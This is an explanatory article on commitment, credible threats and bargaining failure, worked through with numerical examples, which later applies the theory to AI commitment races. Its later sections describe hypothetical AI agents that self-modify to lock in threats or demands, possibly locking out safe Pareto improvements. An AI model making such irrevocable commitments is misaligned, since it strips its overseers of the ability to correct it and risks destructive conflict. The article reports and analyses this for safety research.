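# Commitment, Credible Threats and First-Mover Instability in Strategic Competition, from Bargaining and Deterrence to AI Races

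## The basic ideas: strategic moves, credible threats and the bargaining range

Strategic competition is competition in which each side's best action depends on what it expects the other side to do. Examples include two firms fighting over a market, a union and an employer in a wage dispute, two states with a contested border, and two companies racing to build the same technology. The theory of commitment and credible threats studies how such rivals change each other's expectations, and why they sometimes end up in a fight that both would have preferred to avoid. Economists and nuclear strategists developed much of it during the Cold War using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another. Political scientists later used it to explain wars, and writers on AI now apply it to the competition over advanced AI between companies and between the United States and China.

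The central idea is commitment. A player commits by removing or penalising some of its own later options to change what the other side does. A small game shows how a player can gain by having fewer options.

### An empty threat

Suppose a market has one established firm, the incumbent, and one potential entrant. If the entrant stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 2. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate it and share the market, which gives each firm 1, or fight a price war, which gives each −1. Before the entrant decides, the incumbent announces that it will fight. Should the entrant believe it?

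Game theorists answer by starting at the end, a method they call backward induction. Once the entrant is in, the incumbent chooses between payoffs of 1 and −1, so it accommodates. The entrant can work this out in advance, so it compares 1 for entering with 0 for staying out, and enters with or without the announcement.

The same game looks different as a table, with the entrant's payoff first in each cell:

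| | Incumbent plans to fight | Incumbent plans to accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Entrant enters | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that nobody gains by changing their own plan while the others keep theirs. In one equilibrium, the entrant comes in and the incumbent accommodates it. In another, the incumbent plans to fight and the entrant stays out. The entrant would lose by entering, and the incumbent loses nothing by planning a price war that never happens. The entrant stays out even if it is unsure the incumbent would fight, as long as it puts the chance of a price war above a half. But this equilibrium depends on a plan that the incumbent would drop if the entrant came in.

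The German economist Reinhard Selten devised a test that excludes such cases. A subgame is a part of a game that begins at a single decision, includes everything that can follow, and can stand as a game of its own. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of plans that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, so each player's plan remains that player's best choice at every point, including points that play never reaches. The price-war plan fails in the subgame that begins after entry. Selten introduced the idea in 1965 and named it "subgame perfect" ten years later in his *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. He had found that the test did not remove every difficulty, and he wanted the word "perfect" for a stricter one. He also pointed out that a table like the one above doesn't show which equilibria pass, because the test depends on the order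 of moves and the table leaves that out.

Now suppose that the incumbent acts before the entrant does. It signs an irrevocable contract with an outside party, under which it forfeits 3 if it ever accommodates an entrant. Accommodating would now bring 1 − 3 = −2, and fighting still brings −1, so the incumbent would fight. The entrant, having read the contract, stays out. The incumbent collects its 2 and never pays the penalty. Any penalty above 2 would do, provided that the entrant knows of it. (An incumbent that expects a string of entrants may also have a reputation to protect, which is another way of making people believe it.)

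### Commitments, threats and promises

The economist Thomas Schelling had already described moves of this kind in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where he stated the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Enforcement, Communication, and Strategic Moves* (1980), he distinguished several moves that people lump together in ordinary speech.

An ordinary commitment fixes what one will do, while a threat fixes how one will respond to what the other side does. In Schelling's narrow sense, a threat is a response one would prefer not to carry out when the time came. He called a response one would want to carry out anyway a warning. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat. A threat is credible if the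 threatener would find it in its interest to carry it out when the moment came. Warnings meet that standard from the start, but the incumbent's announcement met it only after the contract.

Schelling argued that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. He was rejecting roughly the view of the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who thought a threat must hurt its target more. If the target believes that the punishment will follow, all that matters is whether the target prefers complying to suffering it. For example, the driver of a new car can threaten to ram an old one, even though his own car would lose more value. The damage to his car matters only because it makes people doubt that he would carry out the threat.

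A promise binds its maker to do something that the other side wants and that the maker would later be tempted not to do. Being able to make a binding promise is also a kind of power. Schelling observed that corporations benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend money to a borrower who lacked it. Similarly, a kidnapper who would like to release his victim has a problem if the victim cannot bind himself to silence. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) points out in *National Security Strategy* that a threat requires a sacrifice from its maker when it fails, while a promise requires one when it succeeds.

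Threats often need promises beside them. Schelling drew a game with this property as a diagram; a story and some numbers make it easier to follow. North occupies a disputed strip of land and can hold it or withdraw. East can then attack or stand down. North's payoff comes first:

| | East stands down | East attacks |
|---|---|---|
| North holds | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| North withdraws | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

Without any commitments, North holds and East stands down, because attacking a defended strip would leave East with 0 instead of 1. Suppose East binds itself to attack if North holds, and North fully believes this. North still holds, because if it withdrew, East could attack it in its exposed position and leave it with 0, whereas fighting from the strip is worth 1. East must also bind itself to leave North alone after a withdrawal. Withdrawing is then worth 2 to North and becomes its best choice, and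 East gets 2 instead of 1.

This additional pledge, called assurance, is a promise that whoever complies with the threat will not suffer the harm anyway. Schelling gave the example of a lone robber with a gun and six bullets who holds up twenty men. The men can beat him without losing anyone if they can visibly commit both to rushing him and to sparing his life once they have caught him. They need the second commitment because a robber who expects to be killed either way has no reason to put down the gun.

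East was practising compellence, which means using a threat to bring about an action. Deterrence means using a threat to prevent one, as the incumbent's threat against entry was meant to do. In practice the two differ largely in timing. A deterring state can announce its threat and then wait indefinitely, acting only if the other side does. Compellence needs a deadline, Slantchev argues, because a target that can put off its answer has in effect refused. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, said he was prepared to wait for a Soviet answer until hell froze over. Slantchev calls this dramatic but bad strategy, since the Soviets could have delayed until the missiles were operational. Deterrence is vulnerable to what he calls salami tactics, in which the opponent advances in steps, each too small to trigger the response.

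### Why costly wars are a puzzle

If threats can be credible and both sides can foresee what they would lose in a fight, it is hard to explain why anyone fights. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard statement of this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He argued that explaining a war requires showing why the two sides could not find a settlement they both preferred to fighting, and that showing each side expected to gain from the war is not enough.

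Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them, and that each values a share in proportion to its size. In a war, the winner takes the whole territory. A wins with probability 0.6, and whoever wins, each side's losses from fighting are equivalent to 0.1 of the territory. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A will accept no peaceful share below 0.5, and B will accept none below 0.3, so A can get at most 0.7. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that give A between 0.5 and 0.7, which both sides prefer to war. In general, if A wins with probability *p*, and the losses from fighting are *a* for A and *b* for B, the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. Its width is *a* + *b*, the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

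In this model, dissatisfaction with the present border doesn't by itself lead to war, as Slantchev shows in a companion lecture. Suppose A holds 0.8 of the territory and B holds 0.2. B expects 0.3 from fighting, so it prefers war to the present border. But A would keep more by ceding slightly more than 0.1 than by fighting, so it has good reason to offer that. The two sides can never both prefer war to the existing division, because their war values add up to only 0.8. Even a state that is certain to lose has some leverage. With *p* = 1 and the same costs, war is worth 0.9 to A after its cost of fighting, so B may get up to a tenth of the territory.

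The range does not determine who gets the 0.2 inside it. If A can seize a share and leave B to accept or fight, backward induction gives A 0.7. If B has that opportunity, A gets 0.5. So the sides can agree that war would be a waste and still have reason to struggle over the 0.2.

Fearon's result requires three assumptions. There must be some true probability of victory, even if the sides disagree about it. Leaders must not love gambling for its own sake, though he allowed that Hitler may have been an exception. The prize must also be divisible. Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because states can pay each other, link one issue to another, or even draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done over construction contracts. He also treated each state as a single rational actor. This excluded leaders who misjudge the costs of war or leave others to bear them, though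 he considered both problems important in practice.

### Two reasons why bargains fail

Fearon's first answer is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it. Each side knows more than the other about its own strength and its resolve, which is the greatest cost or risk it will bear rather than give way. Suppose that A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts A's chance at 0.5. If A then insists on at least 0.7 and B will concede at most 0.6, they will see no deal that both would accept, even though there are still deals that would leave both better off than fighting.

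War can also come when the sides agree about their relative strength. Suppose *p* is again 0.6, but A doesn't know B's cost of fighting, which is 0.3 with probability 0.75 and 0.1 otherwise. B would accept a demand for 0.7 in either case. If A demands 0.9, B accepts if its cost is high and fights if its cost is low. War is worth 0.5 to A, so demanding 0.9 gives A an average of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. A therefore does better by demanding 0.9, despite the one-in-four risk of war. Asking B about its cost wouldn't help, because B would claim to be ready to fight in either case.

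Fearon illustrates the problem with the war of 1904 between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and so refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Telling the Russians this might have brought concessions, but they would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan. The case fits well, but how often wars begin this way is less clear, and Fearon reports a gap in the evidence. If hidden strength were a major cause, leaders whose opponent stood firm in a crisis should have lowered their own estimates of winning. He knew of no clear instance of this, although leaders often revise their views of an opponent's resolve. Disagreements about strength may come more from the difficulty of predicting a war than from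 hidden information.

His other answer is the commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal that is better than war, but the deal fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it and no higher authority can stop it. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns could have lived without the islands, but they feared he would use the improved position to press for more, and he had no way to bind himself against doing so. Fearon suggests this may have contributed to a war that both governments wanted to avoid. Better information would not have solved the problem, since a promise can be worthless even when both sides understand each other perfectly. Commitment problems also arise when attacking first brings a large advantage, and when power is shifting from one side to the other.

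In an arms race, rivals build up their weapons in response to each other's build-up, or in expectation of it. In a security dilemma, steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe. Fearon accepts that the security dilemma may well foster arms races, but neither one explains a war without a reason why the rivals could not strike a bargain.

### Three ways of moving first

"Moving first" can mean being first to commit, first to strike, or first to acquire a decisive technology. Each can bring a first-mover advantage, a gain from acting before a rival, but the source of the gain differs. The incumbent with its contract committed first and gained by changing the entrant's incentives, without having to fight. A state that strikes first gains if it is more likely to win by attacking than by waiting to be attacked. A state or company that acquires a technology first gains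 from the power the technology then brings, which it may use in bargaining without ever using it in war.

One of these advantages can exist without the others. Two states whose nuclear forces could survive an attack and retaliate have little to gain by striking first, yet either may gain by committing first in a border dispute. Acting early does not always help. As Schelling noted, a threat works only if the other side has to act before the threatener does, so the threatener wants to commit before the other side acts and leave the threatened action until afterwards.

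The distinction between striking and acquiring also separates two kinds of war. A preemptive war begins because one side thinks the other is about to attack and that striking first gives it an advantage. If a side instead starts a war because it expects its rival to be stronger later and prefers to fight now, the war is preventive. Fearon thinks preventive motives have been more common in history. A technology race is also more likely to create preventive motives than preemptive ones, since a state that sees a rival close to a decisive technology has a reason to attack even if the rival is not planning to.

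## Gaining by committing first, and what happens when both sides try

A wage dispute illustrates Schelling's claim that the power to bind oneself is bargaining power. A union wants $2 an hour and expects the employer to offer $1.60. Before the talks, its negotiators persuade the members that the employer can afford $2, and that any negotiator who settles for much less must be incompetent. They then can't accept $1.60 without losing control of the members or losing their posts. If the employer knows this and would rather pay $2 than face a strike, it pays $2. As Miettinen (2022) recounts in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, Schelling added that the other side must hear of the commitment before the bargaining starts. National leaders use public statements in much the same way, because backing down would lose them support at home.

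### A leader and a follower in one market

A market with two firms shows how large the gain can be. Each firm chooses how much to produce, production is free, and the price is 12 minus the firms' combined output. A firm earns the most by producing (12 − *q*)/2, where *q* is the other firm's output. When the firms choose at the same time, both outputs fit this formula only if each firm produces 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

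If one firm commits to an output *L* before the other chooses, the follower produces (12 − *L*)/2, and the price is also (12 − *L*)/2. The leader therefore earns *L*(12 − *L*)/2, which is highest when *L* is 6. The follower then produces 3, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9. Economists call this Stackelberg leadership, after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg.

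The leader gains only if it can't change its output later. Once the follower has committed to producing 3, the leader would prefer to cut its own output to 4.5, which would raise its profit to 20.25. A follower that expected the cut would produce more than 3, and the two firms would return to producing 4 each.

If both firms commit to 6, total output is 12, the price is zero and both earn nothing. Suppose that each firm must either commit to 6 or wait, and that neither can see what the other is doing. A firm that waits can respond to a rival that has committed, and if both wait they choose their outputs at the same time:

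| | Firm 2 waits | Firm 2 commits to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 waits | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| Firm 1 commits to 6 | 18, 9 | 0, 0 |

These payoffs have the structure of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other driver has done the same. Similarly, each firm wants to commit if the other waits and wait if the other commits. This gives two equilibria with a leader and a follower, and each firm prefers the one in which it leads. In a third equilibrium, each firm commits with probability 2/11, so about 3% of the time both commit and earn nothing. Each firm then averages about 14.7, which is less than the 16 it would earn if neither could commit.

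### Whether the other side can see the commitment

The follower in the market example sees the leader's output exactly. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) concluded that the first mover loses its advantage entirely if the follower sees that output with a slight error.

A smaller version of the market shows why. The leader can produce either 6 or 4, and the follower either 3 or 4. The follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is right 99 times in 100. If the follower is certain that the leader has chosen 6, it will dismiss a report of 4 as a mistake and produce 3 regardless. The leader can then switch to 4 and earn 20 instead of 18, so the follower has no grounds for its certainty. If each firm has to follow a definite plan, the only equilibrium is for both to produce 4, just as if they had chosen at the same time.

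Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on excluding random choices. Suppose the leader chooses 6 with probability 0.99 and 4 with probability 0.01. A report of 4 is then as likely to be true as false. This makes the follower indifferent between its two outputs, so it can respond by producing 4 about half the time, which removes the leader's gain from secretly switching to 4. The leader averages 17.97, almost the full 18. Van Damme and Hurkens showed that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium of this kind, and that it is close to the one with perfect observation when the error is small.

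Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, studied games with more players and found that at least one of the original equilibrium outcomes nearly always survives when observation is slightly noisy, except when there are special coincidences among the payoffs. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, let the follower pay to observe the leader's action more accurately, and again found an equilibrium in which commitment keeps its full value.

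The behaviour of experienced players also failed to support Bagwell's conclusion in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, an experiment using four versions of a game like his, with signals of different quality. In an experiment by Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy, which Miettinen describes, one side could send a delegate whose pay gave him a reason to reject low offers. The side that sent a delegate earned more, as the theory predicts when the other side can see the contract. But delegation also made the shares more equal when the contract was hidden, which the theory does not predict. Slight errors in observation therefore look like a weak objection to the value of committing first. A much larger problem arises when each side binds itself before it can see anything the other has done.

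### Demands that cannot both be met

The economist Vincent Crawford made the first formal model of this problem in 1982. Two sides simultaneously announce what share of a prize they demand. If the demands add up to more than the prize, each side privately learns its penalty for backing down, which is either zero or more than the whole prize is worth. Each then sticks to its demand or concedes, and if both stick, they get nothing. Crawford found that when the large penalty is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

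The reasoning is simplest in a variant by Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, where both costs become public once the demands are in. Let the prize be worth 1, and give each side a 0.2 chance of the high cost. B demands half, and A considers demanding 0.9:

- With probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, A is stuck and B is free. B concedes, since 0.1 is better than nothing, and A gets 0.9.
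- With probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, both are stuck and A gets nothing.
- With probability 0.8, A is free and can take the half that B is offering.

A averages at least 0.16 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.544 by overreaching, so it prefers this to an even split, and B has the same incentive. Dutta shows that every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement when the chance of the high cost is below a half. If commitments are more likely to hold, overreaching is more dangerous and a peaceful division may be an equilibrium, but there is also one in which the two sides clash.

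Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, reached a harsher result without private information. In their model, an attempt to commit slightly lowers a side's payoff and succeeds with a fixed probability, whatever the demand. If attempts always succeed, three outcomes remain once each side has ruled out strategies that always do worse than another. In two of them, one side takes everything, and in the third, conflict is highly likely. If attempts sometimes fail, the only remaining outcome is that both sides try to claim the whole prize, and conflict follows whenever both attempts succeed.

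For example, suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and has negligible cost, and that two uncommitted sides would evenly split a prize worth 1. If B makes no attempt, A gets 0.5 by staying flexible too and averages 0.95 by trying to claim everything. If B does try to claim everything, A gets something only when B's attempt fails. A then averages 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 by staying flexible and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.095 by making its own attempt. Attempting is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both sides attempt. Both attempts succeed 81% of the time, which destroys the whole prize, and each side averages 0.095 instead of the 0.5 it would get if neither tried.

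The small chance of failure turns Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would gain if both cooperated. In Chicken, a driver who is sure that the other can't swerve has a good reason to swerve. Here, giving way to a committed rival brings so little that a bargainer does better to gamble that the rival's attempt to commit will fail. Modest commitments don't help either, because binding oneself to half brings nothing that a flexible bargainer wouldn't get anyway, and so isn't worth even a small cost.

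This explanation of conflict differs from both of Fearon's because the two sides know each other's position and neither expects the other to break a deal. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) makes this point about its own model, which has three or more parties. If a deal needs everyone's consent, there is always an equilibrium in which agreement is delayed because all the parties make the most aggressive commitments possible, each counting on the others' commitments to fail. If the rules allow a deal that leaves out even one party, the delay disappears, because the others will exclude whoever demands the most.

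### How far the pessimistic result holds

Dutta objects that Ellingsen and Miettinen fix in advance the chance that a commitment succeeds. In his model, each side chooses whether to back down, and the size of the demands affects that choice. When A demands more, B gains less by conceding, so B is more likely to hold out. If the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, and both sides observe the costs with a tiny error, claiming the whole prize is never an equilibrium. Disagreement disappears if both sides face the same uncertain cost, and also if their costs are independent but tend to be high. The objection is strong for political disputes, where the cost of retreat depends on what is on offer, but weaker for commitments that work mechanically and leave their maker no choice.

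In later models by Duozhe Li and by Chung and Wood, which Miettinen reviews, the second side sees the first side's attempt to commit before deciding whether to make its own. The first side then moderates its demand, leaving the second enough that it does not want to risk a clash. With the numbers above, about 0.06 of the prize would be enough. The second side needn't know whether the attempt has succeeded, but it must see exactly how much the first side is demanding. If it sees the demand with the kind of error that Bagwell studied, the conflict can return.

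The loss is smaller if commitments wear off. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) gave each commitment a chance of lapsing over time. The sides begin with incompatible demands and hold out until one commitment lapses, then agree. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the deal. Some field evidence is consistent with this model. A study by Nicholas Kiefer found that the chance of an American labour dispute ending in a given period stays constant as the dispute continues, whereas models based on private information generally predict that it rises. Evidence from insurance claims is mixed.

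The limited laboratory evidence suggests that people overreach less than the theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 students in Jena bargain in pairs over 12 euros. A proposer suggested a division, which a responder accepted or rejected. Rejection left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. In one treatment, the responder could first make a binding commitment to a minimum share. A purely selfish responder would commit to 10 euros, because the proposer would still get the same 2 euros as after a rejection, but no responder did this. Responders' commitments clustered around 6 euros, an even split, and when proposers could commit at the same time, they mostly chose the same. In the late rounds almost every pair reached agreement, whereas rejections remained common without commitments.

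So the power to commit reduced conflict in this experiment, apparently because both sides shared an idea of what was fair. But the commitments never failed, so the experiment did not test the case in which Ellingsen and Miettinen expect the most conflict. A 2010 doctoral thesis by Giwa reported results that support their predictions. It is still an open question whether ideas of fairness would reduce conflict if the stakes were higher or the parties disagreed about what is fair.

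### Commitment races

In most of these models, the sides commit at a fixed time. If they can choose the time, each has a reason to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019) described this danger in *The Commitment Races problem*, with advanced AI systems in mind. His argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats unless it has a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate terms, so each agent wants to commit before it learns that another has done so. This means committing while it still knows little about the world or the other agents.

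An AI that can predict another's commitment may yield before the other has made it, so the agent that commits "first" need not be the one that acts earlier. Whether an agent counts as first depends on how much each has learned about the other by the time it chooses.

This can end badly even when neither agent is greedy. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two artificial general intelligences (AIs that match people at nearly all cognitive work) each alter themselves to punish bullies. For one, bullying is any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains from a deal. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for.

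Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of a resource. A can use all of it, but B can use only 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their shares, so it gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the resource in proportion to the most each could get, which is 100 for A and 50 for B, so it gives A about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they demand about 117 units in total. Each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share and has already committed to retaliate.

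Kokotajlo considers the objection that an intelligent agent would foresee this and wait. He replies that agents would do better as a group if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the others. He also responds to the objection that people rarely fight this way. He argues that an AI could bind itself by changing its code, that others might find its commitments easier to believe, and that it might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. These are conjectures about systems that did not exist when he wrote, and he held his claims only weakly.

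The incentive to commit early is limited, because doing so gains nothing if the rival can't find out in time. If the rival can find out at once, it can adjust before committing itself, and the result may be unfair but need not be a disaster. The danger arises when commitments take effect before others can check them. For example, two AIs might each lock in a demand for 60% of the same resource and only afterwards discover the other's demand. How likely this is depends on how long checking takes compared with committing.

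The assumption that agents give in to threats may also be wrong. If everyone knows that an agent never rewards commitments made to exploit it, nobody gains by making them. But this policy is itself a commitment, and it needs a definition of exploitation, which is what A and B disagreed about. The policy removes the reward for crude bullying, but honest disagreements about fairness can still lead to a clash.

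*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a reply from April 2025, argued that a superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could escape outside influence by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining, more modest claim was that the proposed method might keep a slight overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

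### Commitments that depend on other commitments

An agent could avoid some clashes by making its commitment depend on what others commit to. In the market example, each firm might bind itself to produce 3 if the other makes the same commitment, and 6 if it does not. If both firms do this, each earns 18, more than the 16 from choosing independently. A firm that refused would face a rival producing 6 and could earn at most 9. This arrangement is a cartel, which leaves customers worse off. Kalai and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, a folk theorem, in 2010, which Miettinen mentions. It shows that conditional commitments can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone.

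That generality is also a weakness, because the theorem allows very unequal outcomes and doesn't determine which one occurs. If one firm makes its restraint conditional on an even split and the other insists on a larger share, neither condition is met, so both produce 6 and earn nothing. A waiting period would help with some of these collisions. Each side would announce its commitment, see the other's, and have time to withdraw before either took effect. But each would still want the other to withdraw, as in Chicken.

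In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz developed a version for computer programs called program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before acting. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can cooperate if the other's code is identical to its own and refuse otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither gains by submitting a different one. The test is brittle, since a stray space in either program would end cooperation. Programs that instead try to predict each other's behaviour can get caught in a loop, because each needs the other's answer first. The players must also be able to check that the code they have read is the code that will run. Conditional pledges between AI companies have a similar form, but they are written in ordinary language, so the companies can dispute whether the condition has been met.

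Private information is a further obstacle, because a commitment can hardly depend on something the other side is hiding. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proposed a remedy in which agents disclose private information only under certain conditions. In the earlier example with a hidden cost of war, A demanded 0.9 of the territory and ran a one-in-four risk of war with a low-cost B. That war was worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Suppose B can prove its cost, but will do so only if A is bound to ask a low-cost B for no more than 0.65. A low-cost B then gets 0.35 in peace, and A gets 0.65. A's overall average rises from 0.8 to about 0.84, and the risk of war is gone. The remedy works only if B can prove what it discloses. A program might do this by opening its code to inspection, but a government can't show its resolve in the same way.

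### Making the clash less costly

If the parties can't rule out incompatible commitments, they can still try to limit the damage. A safe Pareto improvement changes how they bargain so that all of them end up better off, whatever strategies they began with. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer formalised the idea. An early version was the surrogate goal, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. For example, an agent might come to care about a worthless token as much as it cares about its property. Anyone threatening the agent could then target the token with equal effect, and if the bargaining failed, only the token would be lost.

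If the two sides in the Ellingsen and Miettinen example arranged for a clash to destroy only half the prize, and split the rest, they would still clash 81% of the time, but each would average about 0.30 of the prize instead of 0.095. This assumes that they bargain exactly as before. If the smaller loss made them readier to clash, some of the benefit would disappear, and in other settings the change could leave one side worse off. The people or programs doing the bargaining therefore have to act as though a clash would still destroy the whole prize.

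DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, argues that the approach is unusually robust because it doesn't shift bargaining power or require the parties to agree on what is fair. He also cautions that it might not be adopted, since an AI or the people overseeing it might lock in a commitment that rules it out, or might weaken the other side's reasons for accepting it. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026), also by DiGiovanni, sets out a plan for testing AI models for these tendencies.

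Finding a suitable arrangement can be difficult too. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studied commitments that others can verify only after the event. In some settings an efficient procedure can determine whether a safe Pareto improvement exists, but in others the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method works in every case. Even when the parties can find an improvement, they have to adopt it before either side commits to refusing any change to how they bargain.

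## Making a threat believable: costs of backing down, automatic response and reputation

The incumbent in the entry game made its threat credible by signing a contract it could not escape. Governments rarely have that option. No court can force a president to go to war, and a state that promises to pay a penalty for backing down can usually refuse to pay it. Leaders therefore rely on weaker methods. They can make retreat costly at home, arrange for the response to happen without a further decision, or build a reputation for doing what they threaten.

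### Tying hands and sinking costs

A costly signal is an action that shows a state's resolve because a less determined state would be unwilling to take it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two kinds. Leaders tie their hands by creating a penalty they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, for example by making a threat on television when voters would hold a retreat against them. Leaders sink costs by spending resources up front, whether or not they later follow through, for example by mobilising troops.

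Suppose a state demands a concession worth 0.2 to it, and dropping the demand is worth 0. Counting the chance of winning, war is worth −0.1 to a resolute state and −0.5 to an irresolute one. Both would rather drop the demand than fight, so neither would carry out a threat made in private.

Now the state makes its threat in public and loses 0.3 if it retreats. If the target refuses, the resolute state loses less by fighting than by retreating, so it fights. The irresolute state still retreats. If the loss from retreating is 0.6 instead, both types fight.

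How much a target learns from a threat depends on which states would make it. Suppose half of all targets would fight regardless of the threat, and the rest would yield if they believed it. With a retreat cost of 0.3, an irresolute state that bluffs gains 0.2 if the target yields and loses 0.3 if the target fights, for an average of −0.05. A resolute state averages +0.05. Only the resolute state makes the threat, so the target has good reason to believe it.

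Bluffing is more attractive if only one target in five would fight. If the other targets believed the threat, an irresolute state would average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.10 by making it. Both kinds of state would then make the threat, so targets could not use it to tell them apart. Raising the retreat cost to 0.6 would end bluffing, because even an irresolute state would rather fight, at a cost of 0.5, than back down. But an irresolute state would still make the threat, since doing so would average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06. One time in five, the higher retreat cost would then lead it to fight a war that it would otherwise have avoided by dropping the demand.

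In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands brings a greater risk of war. A state that ties its hands loses nothing if the threat works, whereas a state that sinks costs loses them whatever happens. Sinking costs also cannot make a state willing to fight. If the resolute state in the example had spent money on a parade of tanks, it would still have preferred dropping the demand to fighting. Real mobilisation usually sinks costs and also ties hands to some extent, because troops already in position improve the odds of winning and so make war a less bad option.

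The political scientist Kai Quek has since argued that the list is incomplete. His paper *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds instalment costs, which a state incurs over time, and reducible costs, which it may later recover in part. In his experiments, all four kinds improved credibility when the costs were high, but reducible costs did so even when they were low.

### Audience costs

The best-known way for a leader to tie hands is through audience costs, the domestic penalties for making a threat abroad and then backing down. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side loses more the longer it holds out. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost of backing down keeps rising. Public pledges by AI companies rely on a similar penalty for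 backing down, with customers, staff and regulators as the audience.

In the example above, suppose the cost of retreat rises by 0.1 a week. After one week, the resolute state would rather fight than retreat. The irresolute state reaches that point after five. A rival that sees the state still escalating in the fourth week has more reason than at the start to think it is resolute, since an irresolute state might have quit by then, but can't be certain. War comes if both sides reach the point where they would rather fight than retreat before either has learned enough to give way.

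In Fearon's model, the military strength and interests that everyone can observe do not directly affect who backs down once a crisis has begun, because both sides took them into account when they entered it. The side whose domestic audience would punish backing down more severely is less likely to give way. Fearon suggested that democracies should therefore be better at sending credible signals.

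Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, points out that Fearon offered the connection between audience costs and democracy as a working hypothesis, and that nothing in the model itself links the two. The model also assumes that backing down brings extra costs, that these grow as the crisis escalates, and that they can grow large enough to make war preferable to backing down. Slantchev doubts that they get that large in practice. He adds that theorists have struggled to explain why voters would want to punish a leader for avoiding a war.

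### Do voters punish an empty threat?

This is hard to test from the historical record. Leaders who expect heavy punishment will avoid threats they may have to drop, so the record may be missing the cases where audience costs would have been highest.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, measured audience costs with experiments inside public opinion surveys. He randomly assigned respondents to read about either a leader who stayed out of a foreign crisis or one who threatened force and then backed down, so the gap in approval between the two groups measures the audience cost. Tomz found such costs across a wide range of conditions, and they grew with the level of escalation. Respondents who disapproved tended to mention the leader's inconsistency, damaged credibility or incompetence.

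But the leader who backed down was inconsistent and had also threatened war, which some people dislike in itself. In *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016), Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger designed an experiment to separate the penalty for inconsistency from the "belligerence cost", the penalty for threatening force in the first place. They concluded that the usual comparison may overstate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two penalties depends on who the leader's supporters are.

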